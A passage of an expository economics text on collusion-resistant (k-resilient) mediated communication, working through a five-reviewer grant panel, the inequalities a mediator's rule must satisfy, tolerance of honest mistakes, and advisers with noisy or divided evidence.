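1. No adviser wants rejection in i and approval in j.
2. At most k advisers want rejection in i.
3. At most k advisers want approval in j.
4. k is at least n/2.

An adviser who violates condition 1 would not join either coalition, so no suitable set of reports can include him. An adviser who wants rejection in state i would not lie in that state, so he must be one of the liars in state j, and condition 2 limits the number of such advisers to k. Condition 3 sets the same limit on advisers who can lie only in state i. Condition 4 is needed because two groups of at most k advisers must together include all n. If all four conditions hold, the remaining advisers want approval in i and rejection in j, so they would lie in either state and can join whichever group has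 room.

Arieli and colleagues count a pact as a threat only if every member strictly gains, so an indifferent adviser never joins one. In the test, an adviser who is indifferent in i therefore counts as wanting rejection there, and one who is indifferent in j counts as wanting approval there. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, instead count any pact in which no member loses and at least one gains. An indifferent adviser could then lie to help someone else, and the mediator would have to satisfy more inequalities.

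For the grant panel with k = 3, seven of the twelve ordered pairs of states pass the test. Together they amount to

x(G) ≤ x(DG) = x(DB) ≤ x(B).

No inequality has B on the left or G on the right, because five reviewers want rejection in B, five want approval in G, and only three can collude. At k = 5 those counts no longer rule out such inequalities, but condition 1 still does, because every reviewer wants rejection in B and at least some want approval in each of the other states. So the same seven inequalities apply for k = 3, 4 and 5. Six of them suit the director, who wants to reject more often in worse states anyway. Only x(DB) ≤ x(DG) makes her worse off.

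### The balance between the camps

The coalition size at which the director can no longer tell DG from DB depends on how evenly the panel is split. Suppose four reviewers are lenient and one is strict, and again at most three can collude. If three name DG and two name DB, at least one of those two is lenient. He would have no reason to name DB if the state were DG, so the state must be DB, and the director can reject. In terms of the test, four reviewers want approval in DG, which exceeds k = 3. The director keeps 0.75 until k reaches 4.

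With five lenient reviewers, she keeps it until k reaches 5. The mediator can reject whenever at least one reviewer names DB, because no lenient reviewer would name it falsely. The two sellers likewise stayed informative as long as they didn't collude. In general, if there are two camps, each wanting one action regardless of which of two disputed states holds, the mediator can tell those states apart as long as k is smaller than the larger camp (or smaller than n/2, if the camps are equal). A five-reviewer panel split three to two is therefore the most vulnerable to pacts of this kind. Balancing a panel so that its biases cancel out increases this risk, because it gives both camps a credible motive for the same disagreement.

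When the whole panel can collude, conditions 2 to 4 always hold and only condition 1 can fail. The decision-maker can then get her full-information payoff exactly when, for every pair of states in which she wants rejection in one and approval in the other, at least one adviser agrees with her in both. If some pair has no such adviser, the test requires x to be no higher in the state where she wants rejection than in the state where she wants approval, which is the reverse of what she wants.

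Different advisers can do this for different pairs of states, which is how the legislature with two regional experts satisfies the condition. Region B's expert agrees with the legislature on laws that harm both regions and laws that harm only region A, and region A's expert does the same for laws that harm only region B. On the grant panel, no reviewer agrees with the director in both disputed states. If one did, he would agree with her in all four states, and the mediator could follow him.

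Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, gives a different criterion for informed experts who collude. Under fairly general conditions, full disclosure is possible if and only if no other outcome Pareto-dominates it for the committee members. The grant panel meets this criterion once the state is known. In G and B every reviewer already gets what he wants, and in a disputed state any change hurts one of the camps. If the reviewers could collude only as a group of five, the majority rule would give the director 0.75. The director gets less under k-resilience because the lenient reviewers can also form their own coalition, and so can the strict ones.

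### Why a short list of inequalities is enough

If each reviewer names one of four states, five reviewers can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of reports, and 20 reviewers can produce about 1.1 trillion. The number of possible coalitions also grows exponentially with the size of the panel. But the number of ordered pairs of states doesn't depend on the number of reviewers. There are m(m − 1) pairs for m states, or twelve for four states, and testing a pair only requires counting what each adviser wants in those two states.

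We can see why the pairs are enough by considering any combination of reports that do not all agree. The mediator must choose a probability of rejection t for that combination, and each state can limit t in one of two ways.

- If the advisers who did not name state i number at most k and all want approval in i, then t must be at least x(i).
- If the advisers who did not name state j number at most k and all want rejection in j, then t must be at most x(j).

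The mediator can find a suitable t if no lower limit exceeds any upper limit. If state i sets a lower limit and state j sets an upper limit on t for the same combination of reports, that combination is ambiguous evidence of the kind that puts x(i) ≤ x(j) on the list. So when x satisfies the whole list, no lower limit exceeds any upper limit. The mediator can then choose any t between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Each combination of reports has its own t, so the choice for one doesn't restrict the choice for another.

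Honest advisers who all know the state always agree, so every constraint compares a unanimous set of reports with some other set. No constraint directly links two sets that both contain disagreement. This rules out longer chains, in which one disputed set constrains a second, which then constrains a state.

For each game and each k, Arieli and colleagues' theorem gives a list of at most about m² inequalities of the form x(i) ≤ x(j). A k-resilient truthful mechanism can implement an outcome x if and only if x satisfies every inequality on the list and the decision-maker is willing to obey. Computing the list takes a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and advisers. Strong k-resilience has a corresponding list, but the test applied to each pair is different.

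The list depends only on which action each adviser wants in each state. The strength of those preferences and the probabilities of the states do not matter, because pacts are judged state by state. With two actions, the members of a coalition that gains in a given state all want the same action chosen more often, so an adviser with a million dollars at stake imposes the same constraints as one with a mild preference.

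### Finding the decision-maker's best rule

The best k-resilient rule for the decision-maker solves the following problem.

Maximise V(x), her expected payoff from following the advice,

subject to x(i) ≤ x(j) for every pair on the list, and 0 ≤ x(ω) ≤ 1 for every state.

This is a linear program, meaning the objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, and standard software solves such problems quickly even with thousands of states. As with two advisers, the designer can leave out the obedience conditions because a constant rule satisfies every inequality on the list. Arieli and colleagues point out that the same method can find the outcome that is best for a particular adviser or that maximizes everyone's total payoff. In those cases the designer has to restore the two obedience conditions, because the decision-maker may refuse to go along with an outcome that suits an adviser.

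Small problems can be solved by hand. As with two advisers, at least one best rule uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, so we only need to decide which states to reject in. If x(i) ≤ x(j) is on the list, a rule that rejects in i must also reject in j. For the grant panel with k = 3, 4 or 5, this leaves four rules.

| Reject in | Director's payoff |
|---|---|
| No state | 0 |
| B only | (2 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 |
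| DG, DB and B | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Every state | 0 |

Her best payoff is therefore 0.5, whether she approves both disputed states, gaining 1 in one and losing 1 in the other, or rejects both. Telling them apart would have added 0.25. When a rule has to treat two states alike, the loss is always the smaller of the two amounts at stake, weighted by probability. If a DG grant were worth 3 instead of 1, she would approve both disputed states and earn (2 + 3 − 1)/4 = 1, compared with 1.25 under full information, again a loss of 0.25.

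The director is also indifferent between these two rules and any mixture of them, such as tossing a coin in the disputed states. All of them satisfy the inequalities, but they differ in how well they resist pacts that reviewers make before learning the state. Such pacts are plausible when there is little time to talk later. Han, Tao and colleagues give the example of online workers who have 30 seconds to label an image after seeing it, so they can only agree on their answers in advance.

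Suppose the mediator tosses a coin in both disputed states, and each lenient reviewer has 3 at stake in DB and 1 in DG, while each strict reviewer has the reverse. All five can agree beforehand to name B when the state is DG and G when it is DB. Each reviewer then gains half of 3 in one disputed state and loses half of 1 in the other, so all five gain overall. The director now funds DB grants and rejects DG grants, and her payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

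If the mediator instead approves unless the state is B, this pact fails. The lenient reviewers get what they want in every state, so no pact can make any of them better off, whatever the stakes. The two strict reviewers would have to act without them, and the rule deters the pair in each state. Rejecting unless the state is G works equally well, with the roles of the two camps swapped. Both rules tie with the coin toss in the linear program, and it seems sensible to break such ties by choosing a rule that gives some camp everything it wants.

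### How her payoff falls as coalitions grow

The table below gives the director's best payoff under the two forms of resilience.

| Largest coalition, k | k-resilient | Strongly k-resilient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When k is at most 2, honest reviewers always form a majority, so the reviewers' preferences don't matter. At k = 3 the lenient reviewers can act together, and the director can no longer tell DG from DB. Under plain resilience, she does no worse when four or five reviewers can collude, because a coalition that large must include members of both camps, and in a disputed state no lie can please both. In G and B all the reviewers already get the action they want.

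Under strong resilience, where a single winner is enough to make a pact a threat, the test for a pair of states is much easier to pass. When k is more than half of n but less than n, x(i) ≤ x(j) is on the list whenever at least one adviser wants approval in i and at least one wants rejection in j. The mediator can no longer reason that an adviser would have had no motive for a particular lie, since someone else may have supplied the motive. (If k is exactly half of n, these must be two different advisers, because each of the two possible coalitions then needs a beneficiary of its own.)

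For the grant panel, this easier test produces the same seven inequalities at k = 3 and k = 4, so the payoff is again 0.5. This match depends on the 3–2 split. With four lenient reviewers and one strict reviewer, the director would keep 0.75 at k = 3 under plain resilience but only 0.5 under strong resilience. Under strong resilience, a lenient reviewer's report of DB, even if true, no longer proves anything, because the strict reviewer might have paid him to make it.

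An adviser who shares the director's wishes loses his value in the same way. Suppose reviewer 3, like the director, wanted approval in DG and rejection in DB. Under plain resilience, the director would get 0.75 for every k. Under strong resilience, her payoffs would still be 0.75, 0.5 and 0, because a rule that relies on the reviewer's good intentions fails if someone bribes him or takes over his account.

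She still gets 0.5 at k = 4 because one reviewer remains honest. Suppose the state is DG and a strict reviewer controls four of the five reports. He can have all four name B, but the fifth reviewer still names DG. The mediator can respond to any such mix of B and DG reports as it would to a disputed state, so the strict reviewer gains nothing. This response does no harm in B, because all the reviewers want rejection there and none has a reason to report DG falsely.

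At k = 5 the whole panel can collude, leaving no honest report, so five false reports of B look exactly like five true ones. In a disputed state one reviewer wants approval and another wants rejection, and strong resilience must protect against either of them controlling the whole panel. If x were higher in any other state than in DG, the strict reviewer would have everyone name that state. If x were lower in some other state, a lenient reviewer would do the same. So x must be equal in all four states, and the director learns nothing from the reports. More generally, if the advisers on any panel disagree in even one state, only constant rules are strongly n-resilient.

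The director gets 0 in this last result only because the rule has to work whoever controls the accounts. If she knew that one lenient person controlled all five, she could safely approve unless the report was B, and would earn 0.5. A platform designer who suspects false accounts may therefore do better by finding out who owns them than by looking for a rule that is safe against every possible owner.

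### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is exact, but it relies on several assumptions, most importantly that there are only two actions. With two actions, advisers who disagree have directly opposed interests, but a third action can give them a common interest. Suppose the director could also postpone the decision, and the mediator tosses a coin between approval and rejection in a disputed state. Each reviewer values his preferred action at 1, the opposite action at 0 and a delay at 0.6. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to everyone, so all five would gain from reporting a state in which the mediator recommends a delay. A single probability x(ω) also cannot describe a choice among three actions, so the constraints no longer take the simple form x(i) ≤ x(j).

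Best and colleagues note that with more than two actions, it may not be safe to drop the obedience conditions when looking for the decision-maker's best mechanism, and they credit Whitmeyer with a counterexample. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) builds on the earlier results for two advisers and analyzes which filter on their information is best for the decision-maker, but it also uses a two-action setting.

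The mediator must also know what each adviser wants in each state. Suppose that at most three reviewers can collude and the mediator wrongly believes that reviewer 4 is lenient. The mediator then thinks the split is 4–1 and uses the rule that gives the director 0.75. If reviewers 4 and 5 both name DB while the others name DG, the mediator concludes that the state is DB, since a lenient reviewer would not make that up. But reviewer 4 is strict, so the two can block every DG grant by naming DB, and the director gets 0.5. This mistake leaves her no worse off than she would be under the best rule for the true panel, but other mistakes could leave her worse off.

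The assumption of a shared prior matters less for the advisers than for the decision-maker. The advisers know the state, so their prior beliefs don't affect pacts they make after learning it. The decision-maker's prior matters because she follows a recommendation only if she expects it to be good. For example, if the mediator approves unless the state is B, an approved grant is worth 2/3 to the director on average under the shared prior. If she instead thought DB was five times as likely as G or DG, she would expect to lose from an approved grant and would ignore the advice.

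Full information is a more restrictive assumption, because the argument relies on honest advisers always agreeing. Arieli and colleagues extend the theorem to advisers with different information, provided that an adviser's preferences do not depend on which coalition he joins.

Later work on voting relaxes full information differently, by giving each voter a private signal that may be wrong. Deng et al. (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, study two groups of voters who want opposite decisions in each state. The goal is to reach the decision the larger group would choose if everyone knew the state. They give a simple mechanism for majorities above a certain size, in which honesty is an equilibrium and every equilibrium reaches that decision. Below that size, when the groups are close to equal, they prove under mild technical assumptions that no mechanism can do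 this. Their notion of equilibrium allows coalitions of any size.

The result is different when coalitions are limited in size. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) considers majority voting in the same kind of conflict and calculates what share of voters can collude before the larger group loses its preferred result. Below this threshold, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the probability that the vote reaches the larger group's informed choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The larger group has to keep its expected share of the vote far enough above one half in both states to withstand a deviating coalition. The threshold stays above zero even when the larger group is barely a majority.

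As on the grant panel, evenly matched camps are the hardest case, and a bound on coalition size recovers part of what is lost when collusion is unlimited. But Han and colleagues measure success by what the majority of voters want, and an outside decision-maker may want something else. On the grant panel, an informed majority would approve unless the state is B, which would give the director 0.5, while her own choice would give her 0.75.

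### Coalitions that share their gains

Arieli and colleagues leave open what happens when a coalition deviates whenever its members' total payoff rises. This would be the natural assumption for advisers who can pay one another or who belong to the same company. Any rule that resists such coalitions is k-resilient, as defined in the table, because a lie that benefits every member also raises the total. Any strongly k-resilient rule resists them, because the total can rise only if at least one member gains.

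For the grant panel, this settles the cases k = 3 and k = 4, where both columns of the table give 0.5. At k = 5 the answer lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends on how much each reviewer has at stake. If the panel's total payoff is higher with approval in both disputed states, the mediator can approve unless all five reviewers name B. If the total is higher with rejection in both, the mediator can reject unless all five name G. The director keeps 0.5 in either case. If the total favours approval in one disputed state and rejection in the other, the whole panel would jointly name whichever state gives it the action it wants, unless x is at its highest in the first and its lowest in the second. Since the smaller coalitions already force x to be equal in those two states, it must then be equal everywhere, and the director gets 0.

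In the general case, whether a coalition wants approval depends on who its members are and how much each has at stake, not just on how many there are. Adding one adviser with a large stake can therefore reverse what the whole group wants. The short test for each pair of states no longer applies, because it relied on every member wanting the same action.

Advisers who can make payments also may not reach the highest total payoff. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies a single adviser and a decision-maker who can each promise payments that depend on the action and the verified state. In one example with two states and two actions, every equilibrium without payments gives the two players a total of 6. When both can make binding promises at the same time, there is also an equilibrium with a total of 5, because each side's promises make it too costly for the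 other to move back to the better outcome. Coalitions of advisers might have the same problem, and assuming that they maximise their total payoff would then overstate what they can achieve.

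## What the mediator does when the reports disagree

The linear program determines x, which specifies what the mediator recommends when every adviser names the same state. The mediator also needs a response to every set of reports that disagree. Honest advisers who know the state never send such reports, so these responses do not affect anyone's payoff in equilibrium. But they make a joint lie unprofitable, and they determine what the decision-maker gets when an honest adviser makes a mistake.

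### Working out one entry

Arieli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the mediator can compute each response separately and quickly. Their algorithm takes the game, an outcome x that some k-resilient rule can implement, and one set of reports. It returns t, the probability of recommending action 0 after those reports. When the reports do not all match, t must lie within the lower and upper limits described in the previous section. A state can set a limit, equal to x(state), only if at most k advisers did not name it. The limit is a lower limit if all these dissenters strictly prefer action 1 in that state, and an upper limit if they all strictly prefer action 0.

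Any t from L to U will do, where L is the highest lower limit (or 0 if there is none) and U is the lowest upper limit (or 1 if there is none). Arieli and colleagues choose t = 1 if no state sets an upper limit, t = 0 if there is an upper limit but no lower one, and the midpoint, (L + U)/2, if there are both. The extreme values are meant to deter lies. When there is no upper limit, no coalition that wants action 0 could have sent these reports, so the mediator can safely recommend action 0 and disappoint any coalition that wants action 1.

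Under strong k-resilience, one dissenter who wants action 1 is enough to set a lower limit, and one who wants action 0 is enough to set an upper limit. If the dissenters in a state want different actions, that state sets both limits, so t must equal x(state).

The calculation is short because the mediator checks each adviser once for each state. With 20 advisers and four states, that makes 80 checks. The whole table has at least mᵏ entries for m states, since it has to cover everything that k liars could send, but the mediator receives only one set of reports and needs only the entry for that set. Anyone who knows the rule can do the same calculation beforehand to see what result a given lie would produce.

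### Four advisers who split evenly

In the earlier example with four advisers, coalitions of two could form. Advisers 2, 3 and 4 wanted action 1 in state 1, and advisers 1, 2 and 3 wanted action 0 in state 2. The only requirement was x(state 1) ≤ x(state 2). Suppose x(state 1) = 0.2 and x(state 2) = 0.8.

Arieli and colleagues give a simple rule for combining the four advisers' reports. If at least three advisers name the same state, the mediator takes action 0 with the probability set for that state, which is 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. If they split two against two, it uses the midpoint, 0.5. A single liar therefore can't change the probability. Two liars can move it to 0.5, but in either state at least one of them loses by doing so. In state 1, for example, their lie makes action 0 more likely, but three of the four advisers want action 1, so any pair includes at least one of those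 three.

The general procedure produces a different table for the same game. Suppose adviser 1 wants action 0 in both states and adviser 4 wants action 1 in both. Of the six ways the reports can split two against two, only the two in which adviser 1 names state 1 and adviser 4 names state 2 get the midpoint. In the other four, the default is 0 or 1. If only adviser 3 names state 2, the default is to recommend action 0 with certainty, while the simple rule keeps the probability at 0.2. Both tables are 2-resilient and lead to the same actions when everyone is honest, but they differ in what happens after a mistake.

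### Five reviewers who split three to two

On the grant panel, t is the probability of rejection. Reviewers 1 to 3 are lenient and want approval unless the state is B, while reviewers 4 and 5 are strict and want rejection unless it is G. At k = 2, the director can reject in exactly the states DB and B. At k = 3, suppose she uses one of her best rules and approves unless the state is B. The table shows what the procedure allows when three reviewers name one disputed state and two name the other.

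| Name DG | Name DB | t allowed at k = 2 | Default at k = 2 | t allowed at k = 3 | Default at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 0 | approve | 0 | approve |
| 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 to 1 | approve | 0 | approve |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 0 to 1 | reject | 0 to 1 | reject |

In the first row, the mediator approves for both values of k, but for different reasons. At k = 2, the state can only be DG, where the two strict dissenters want rejection, so t can be at most x(DG) = 0. At k = 3, the reports are the ambiguous ones from the previous section, so t must equal the value the director has chosen for both disputed states. That value is 0 here, but would be 1 if she had chosen to reject in both.

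In the second row at k = 2, three reviewers name DB and at most two can be lying, so the state is DB and the director wants to reject. The default is still to approve, because approval disappoints the strict dissenters. The constraints also allow rejection, which would be the result under the majority rule. In the third row, the dissenters include members of both camps, so no pact could have produced the reports and the mediator can do anything.

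### The cost of an honest mistake

Suppose k = 3, four reviewers name G and one names DB. Four reviewers dissent from DB, which is more than k, so only G remains. The lone dissenter wants approval in G, so t must be at least x(G) = 0, with no upper limit. The default is therefore t = 1, and the director loses a grant worth 2 to her because one reviewer reported incorrectly, even though approval (t = 0) also satisfies the constraint.

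When one reviewer disagrees with the rest, the director by default takes the action that the dissenter does not want in the state the others name. In G and B she wants the same action as every reviewer, so punishing the dissenter also hurts her. If exactly one reviewer makes a mistake, and it is equally likely to be any of the five, she rejects every good grant and funds every bad one. The effects in the two disputed states cancel out, so her average payoff is −0.5 instead of 0.5, which is worse than if she ignored the panel.

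The mediator can easily fix this by using a state's value of x whenever more than k advisers name that state. Every other state then has more than k dissenters and sets no limit, and the named state's own limits are satisfied automatically. On the grant panel at k = 3, the mediator can follow any four reviewers who agree. One mistake then does not hurt the director, and no coalition of up to three reviewers gains a way to benefit from misreporting.

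When only three reviewers agree, the designer has to decide which kind of trouble is more likely. Suppose the mediator rejects only if at least q reviewers name B. Setting q to 3, 4 or 5 gives the director her 0.5 and is k-resilient for every k, because only the two strict reviewers ever want rejection outside state B, and they cannot supply three reports. The three values of q differ in how many wrong reports the mediator can tolerate.

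| Reports of B needed to reject | Mistakes tolerated when the state is B | False reports of B tolerated in other states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

With q = 3, the strict reviewers can exploit the lenient reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the strict reviewers always name B when the state is DG. If the lenient reviewers report correctly, the grant is still approved and the strict reviewers lose nothing by lying. If one lenient reviewer names B by mistake, the grant fails. Even a small chance of such a mistake makes the lie worthwhile, although the rule is k-resilient when nobody errs. With q = 4, the strict reviewers would need two mistakes, but two mistakes are also enough to get a bad grant approved. If each reviewer independently errs 2 percent of the time, about 0.4 percent of bad grants would be approved this way, compared with about 9 percent under the default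 entries, where a single mistake is enough. On these numbers, q = 4 looks like a sensible compromise.

Tolerance can also sustain a false agreement. With q = 4, suppose all five reviewers name B although the grant is good. No reviewer can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium even though all five want approval. Under the default entries, a reviewer who named G instead would get the grant approved, so the agreement would break down. The default punishments therefore have some use, though they are harsh on mistakes.

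Gavan and Penta prove in *Safe Implementation* that this conflict is general. They require every equilibrium to produce the intended result, and they require the result after up to k players deviate to still be acceptable in the true state. Suppose the designer intends one result per state, and in at least one state that result is the only acceptable one. Then only a constant rule meets both requirements. This is because a set of reports is an equilibrium in every state if no single player can change its result. The grant panel's rules can vary with the state only because not all of their equilibria have to be good.

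Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, avoids the conflict by changing what counts as an equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be a best response no matter who the faulty players are or what they do, as long as there are at most k of them. On the grant panel with q = 4 and one possible faulty reviewer, the false agreement on B fails this test. If one reviewer names G, another does better to name G too, since B then has only three reports. Honest reporting passes the test. Eliaz shows that a designer can implement a broad class of choice rules in this way when the number of players, n, is at least three and fewer than n/2 − 1 of them are faulty, which allows one faulty reviewer out of five.

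A designer could also treat disagreement as a statistical problem. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) assumes that some experts always tell the truth while the rest may report anything, and seeks to minimise the decision-maker's worst-case regret. If the share of adversaries is small enough, the best method for yes-or-no decisions is a randomised truncated mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme reports). The mediator does not need to know what anyone wants to use this method. But the method assumes that some experts are honest, whereas the limits L and U are meant to give advisers a reason to be honest.

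### What the mediator must be able to do

These rules work only if the mediator hides the reports from the director. Suppose k = 3, the rule is to approve unless the state is B, and all five reviewers report DB. The mediator recommends approval, and the director agrees because approved grants are good for her on average. If she could read the reports, she would reject. The lenient reviewers would expect this and stop reporting DB honestly. She would in effect be trying to reject in DB and approve in DG, which no 3-resilient rule can do.

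Keeping each report secret from the other reviewers also helps. If the strict reviewers could see the other reports before sending their own, they would know when a colleague's mistake had made a lie profitable. Secrecy makes bribery harder too, because a briber can judge only from the recommendation whether he got the false report he paid for.

*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) shows another benefit of private communication in games where the informed players also act, such as firms that each know the demand for their own product and set their own prices. A firm wants its rivals to charge more, so it has a reason to exaggerate its demand. The mediator can offset this by sometimes telling the firms when all of them have reported low demand. A firm that reports low demand then gives up some influence over its rivals' prices but learns more about them. Public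 messages cannot provide this reward, because a firm hears the same messages from its rivals whatever it says. In this pricing game, public talk conveys nothing if equilibrium prices are above marginal cost, but a mediator can sometimes get the firms to share information.

The mediator doesn't need to randomise when it works for the decision-maker. She can always choose a best outcome whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the mediator can then fill every other entry with 0 or 1 too. It does need to randomise for some other outcomes, such as the best one for the two advisers in the six-state example, where it recommends action 0 always in state 2 and with probability 10/19 in state 3. The decision-maker is then indifferent about following a recommendation of 0. If she learned that the draw had selected action 0 for state 3, states 2 and 3 would be equally likely after that recommendation.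 Action 1 would be worth 0.95 to her and action 0 would be worth 0.5, so she would disobey. The mediator must therefore keep the draw secret from her, which also makes it hard for her to check that the draw was fair.

*Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2008) suggests that the advisers could make the draw themselves through a jointly controlled lottery. For example, two parties could each secretly choose a number from 0 to 18. The mediator would add the numbers, divide by 19 and recommend action 0 if the remainder is below 10. If either party chooses uniformly at random, the probability of recommending action 0 is 10/19, whatever the other does. Two colluding advisers could still fix the result, so at least one number should come from someone outside the coalition.

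Gerardi and colleagues point out that a lottery still requires commitment, because someone has to act on the result. In their scheme, the decision-maker sometimes rewards an expert who agrees with the majority by taking the action he likes best, even if she would now prefer another. On the grant panel, a mediator that cares about the director is similarly tempted to break the rule whenever all the reviewers name DB. Recommending rejection would save her 1 on that occasion, but reviewers who expected it would no longer report DB honestly. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that it helps to fix the rule before the experts learn anything, as courts do with juries. A decision-maker who consults one panel after another may also keep to her rule to protect her reputation.

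A designer who cannot commit to certain punishments has fewer rules available. In an example by Gavan and Penta, a competition authority wants to open three national markets unless all the firms prefer the status quo. To stop the firms from colluding when demand is high, it has to threaten to let one of them go bankrupt. If carrying out that threat would be politically impossible when demand is low, the authority cannot use it when demand is high either, because it relies on the firms' reports to tell the two situations apart. It then has to keep the status quo in both.

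Cryptography can replace some of the trust. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how a designer can use zero-knowledge proofs to commit to a rule without publishing it. These proofs convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The players can verify the rule's incentives and its result without needing a mediator. This would suit a director who does not want reviewers to know how much each kind of grant is worth to her. For the advice game, the proofs would also have to hide the individual reports from her.

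An AI system could also act as the mediator. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party that keeps no memory between uses and operates under strict controls on what information can leave. This would help keep reports private, but it assumes that the model is trustworthy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI system can credibly commit to erasing private information, while people cannot forget at will. It also warns that such commitments can backfire by preventing recourse when the stakes are high. A mediator that nobody can override will carry out a recommendation even if it is based on a reviewer's mistake. The designer should therefore build tolerance for mistakes into the table beforehand, because letting reviewers correct their reports after seeing the recommendation would give coalitions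 a second chance to lie.

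## Advisers who see different or noisy evidence

The rules so far rely on every honest adviser seeing the same state, so that disagreement between reports proves somebody lied or made a mistake. Most real advisers see evidence that is incomplete or partly wrong, so they often disagree even when honest. Suppose three honest advisers each judge whether a product is good or bad, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three agree only 52 percent of the time, so a mediator that punished every disagreement would punish honest panels almost half the time.

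Incomplete evidence gives coalitions a second way to gain. Besides coordinating their lies, which is all that fully informed advisers can do, advisers with different evidence can share what they have seen and choose their reports knowing more than any of them knew alone.

### Advisers whose wishes depend on their coalition

Arieli and colleagues extend their model to advisers with different information. A signal profile lists one signal for each adviser. The profile is random, and everyone knows how likely each one is. Each adviser sees only his own signal, but payoffs depend on the whole profile and the action. The mediator asks each adviser for his signal, and x now gives the probability of recommending action 0 for each profile instead of each state.

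An adviser's preferred action may depend on whom he has talked to, which makes the problem difficult. In Arieli and colleagues' example, each of five advisers sees a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the action matches the majority of the five signals, and 0 otherwise. If the signals are (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), adviser 1 wants different actions in different coalitions.

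| Adviser 1 shares signals with | Signals he knows | Chance that most signals are 0 | Action he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 11/16 | 0 |
| Advisers 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advisers 4 and 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

When he pools signals with advisers 4 and 5, action 1 is better for him unless both of the signals he hasn't seen are 0, which has probability 1/4. In this profile both are 0, so pooling leads him to favor the wrong action.

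The test for fully informed advisers starts by counting how many want each action in a given state, but here adviser 1 cannot be counted on either side. Arieli and colleagues therefore assume *k-separability*, which means that for every signal profile, each adviser wants the same action in every coalition of up to k members that he could join. Since a coalition can have just one member, an adviser's own signal determines which action he wants, and nothing that k − 1 other advisers could tell him would change that.

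Fully informed advisers satisfy this condition because their colleagues have nothing to add. So do advisers with fixed biases, such as sellers who want a sale whatever the quality, and regional experts who know and care only about a law's effects on their own region. Advisers who want the right answer but may have misread the evidence usually don't satisfy it, because hearing from colleagues can change their minds.

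A game that is not separable can still have a good resilient rule. In the five-adviser example, suppose the decision-maker also wants to match the majority of the signals. The mediator can recommend the action named in the most reports. This gives everyone the best possible payoff in every profile, so no coalition can gain by lying. Separability matters for the method that finds all the resilient rules.

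### What Theorems 3 and 4 add

For k-separable games, Arieli and colleagues' Theorem 3 extends their full-information result from states to signal profiles. If m profiles can occur, a k-resilient rule can implement an outcome exactly when the outcome satisfies every inequality in a list of at most about m² and passes the obedience test. Theorem 4 likewise extends the algorithm that computes the mediator's response to any one set of reports. Both theorems also cover strong k-resilience, and both calculations run in time polynomial in m and the number of advisers.

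But m can be very large. Twenty advisers with independent yes-or-no signals can produce 1,048,576 profiles, and each new adviser doubles that number. The method is more practical when signals are closely related. For example, if there are four states and at most one of the 20 advisers can misread the state, only 244 profiles can occur.

How closely the advisers' signals are related also affects what the mediator can punish. If the reports describe a combination of signals that could not have occurred, somebody must have misreported, and the mediator can choose a response that deters the lie. When the signals are independent, however, every combination of reports might be honest, so the mediator cannot reserve a response for punishment, because an honest panel that sent the same reports would receive it too.

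Arieli and colleagues leave open whether efficient algorithms exist without k-separability. They also only outline the proofs of these two theorems. The step that replaces states with profiles needs care because it compares profiles one at a time, as if a coalition knew the signals of the advisers outside it. This test can be too strict, because a lie that would benefit the coalition against some outside reports may not help it on average. It can also be too lenient, because an adviser may want approval on average even though his report matters only in cases where he would want rejection.

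### Evidence divided among advisers

A two-adviser example from Best and colleagues shows how the profile-by-profile test can be too strict. Each adviser sees an independent signal that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If the decision-maker accepts a proposal, she gets the sum of the signals and each adviser gets that sum plus 3. If she rejects it, everyone gets 0. The advisers therefore always want her to accept, while she wants to accept only if the sum is positive.

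A single adviser who saw both signals would be useless to the mediator, like the lone seller. If each adviser sees only one signal, the mediator can use the following rule.

| Sum of the two reports | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An adviser whose signal is −1 or 0 gains nothing by exaggerating it by one step. If the true sum is −1, the reported sum becomes 0 and the proposal passes, which is worth 2 to him. If the true sum is 0, the reported sum becomes 1, and he loses two-thirds of an acceptance worth 3, which is also 2. He finds these two cases equally likely, so the gain and loss cancel on average. Larger exaggerations and understatements don't help him either.

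This gives the decision-maker 4/27, or about 0.148, a third of the 4/9 she would get if she knew both signals. Best and colleagues also find a more complicated rule that gives her 10/63, or about 0.159. It lowers the chance of acceptance to 3/7 after two reports of 0, but always accepts after one report of −1 and one of 1, although both pairs sum to 0.

The game is k-separable because the advisers want acceptance whatever they learn. But the profile-by-profile test would allow only constant rules, even for k = 1, because in every profile each adviser would prefer whichever report made acceptance more likely. Best and colleagues' rule works because each adviser must report without knowing the other's signal. The list in Theorem 3 therefore does not exactly describe what a mediator can do when advisers know only their own evidence.

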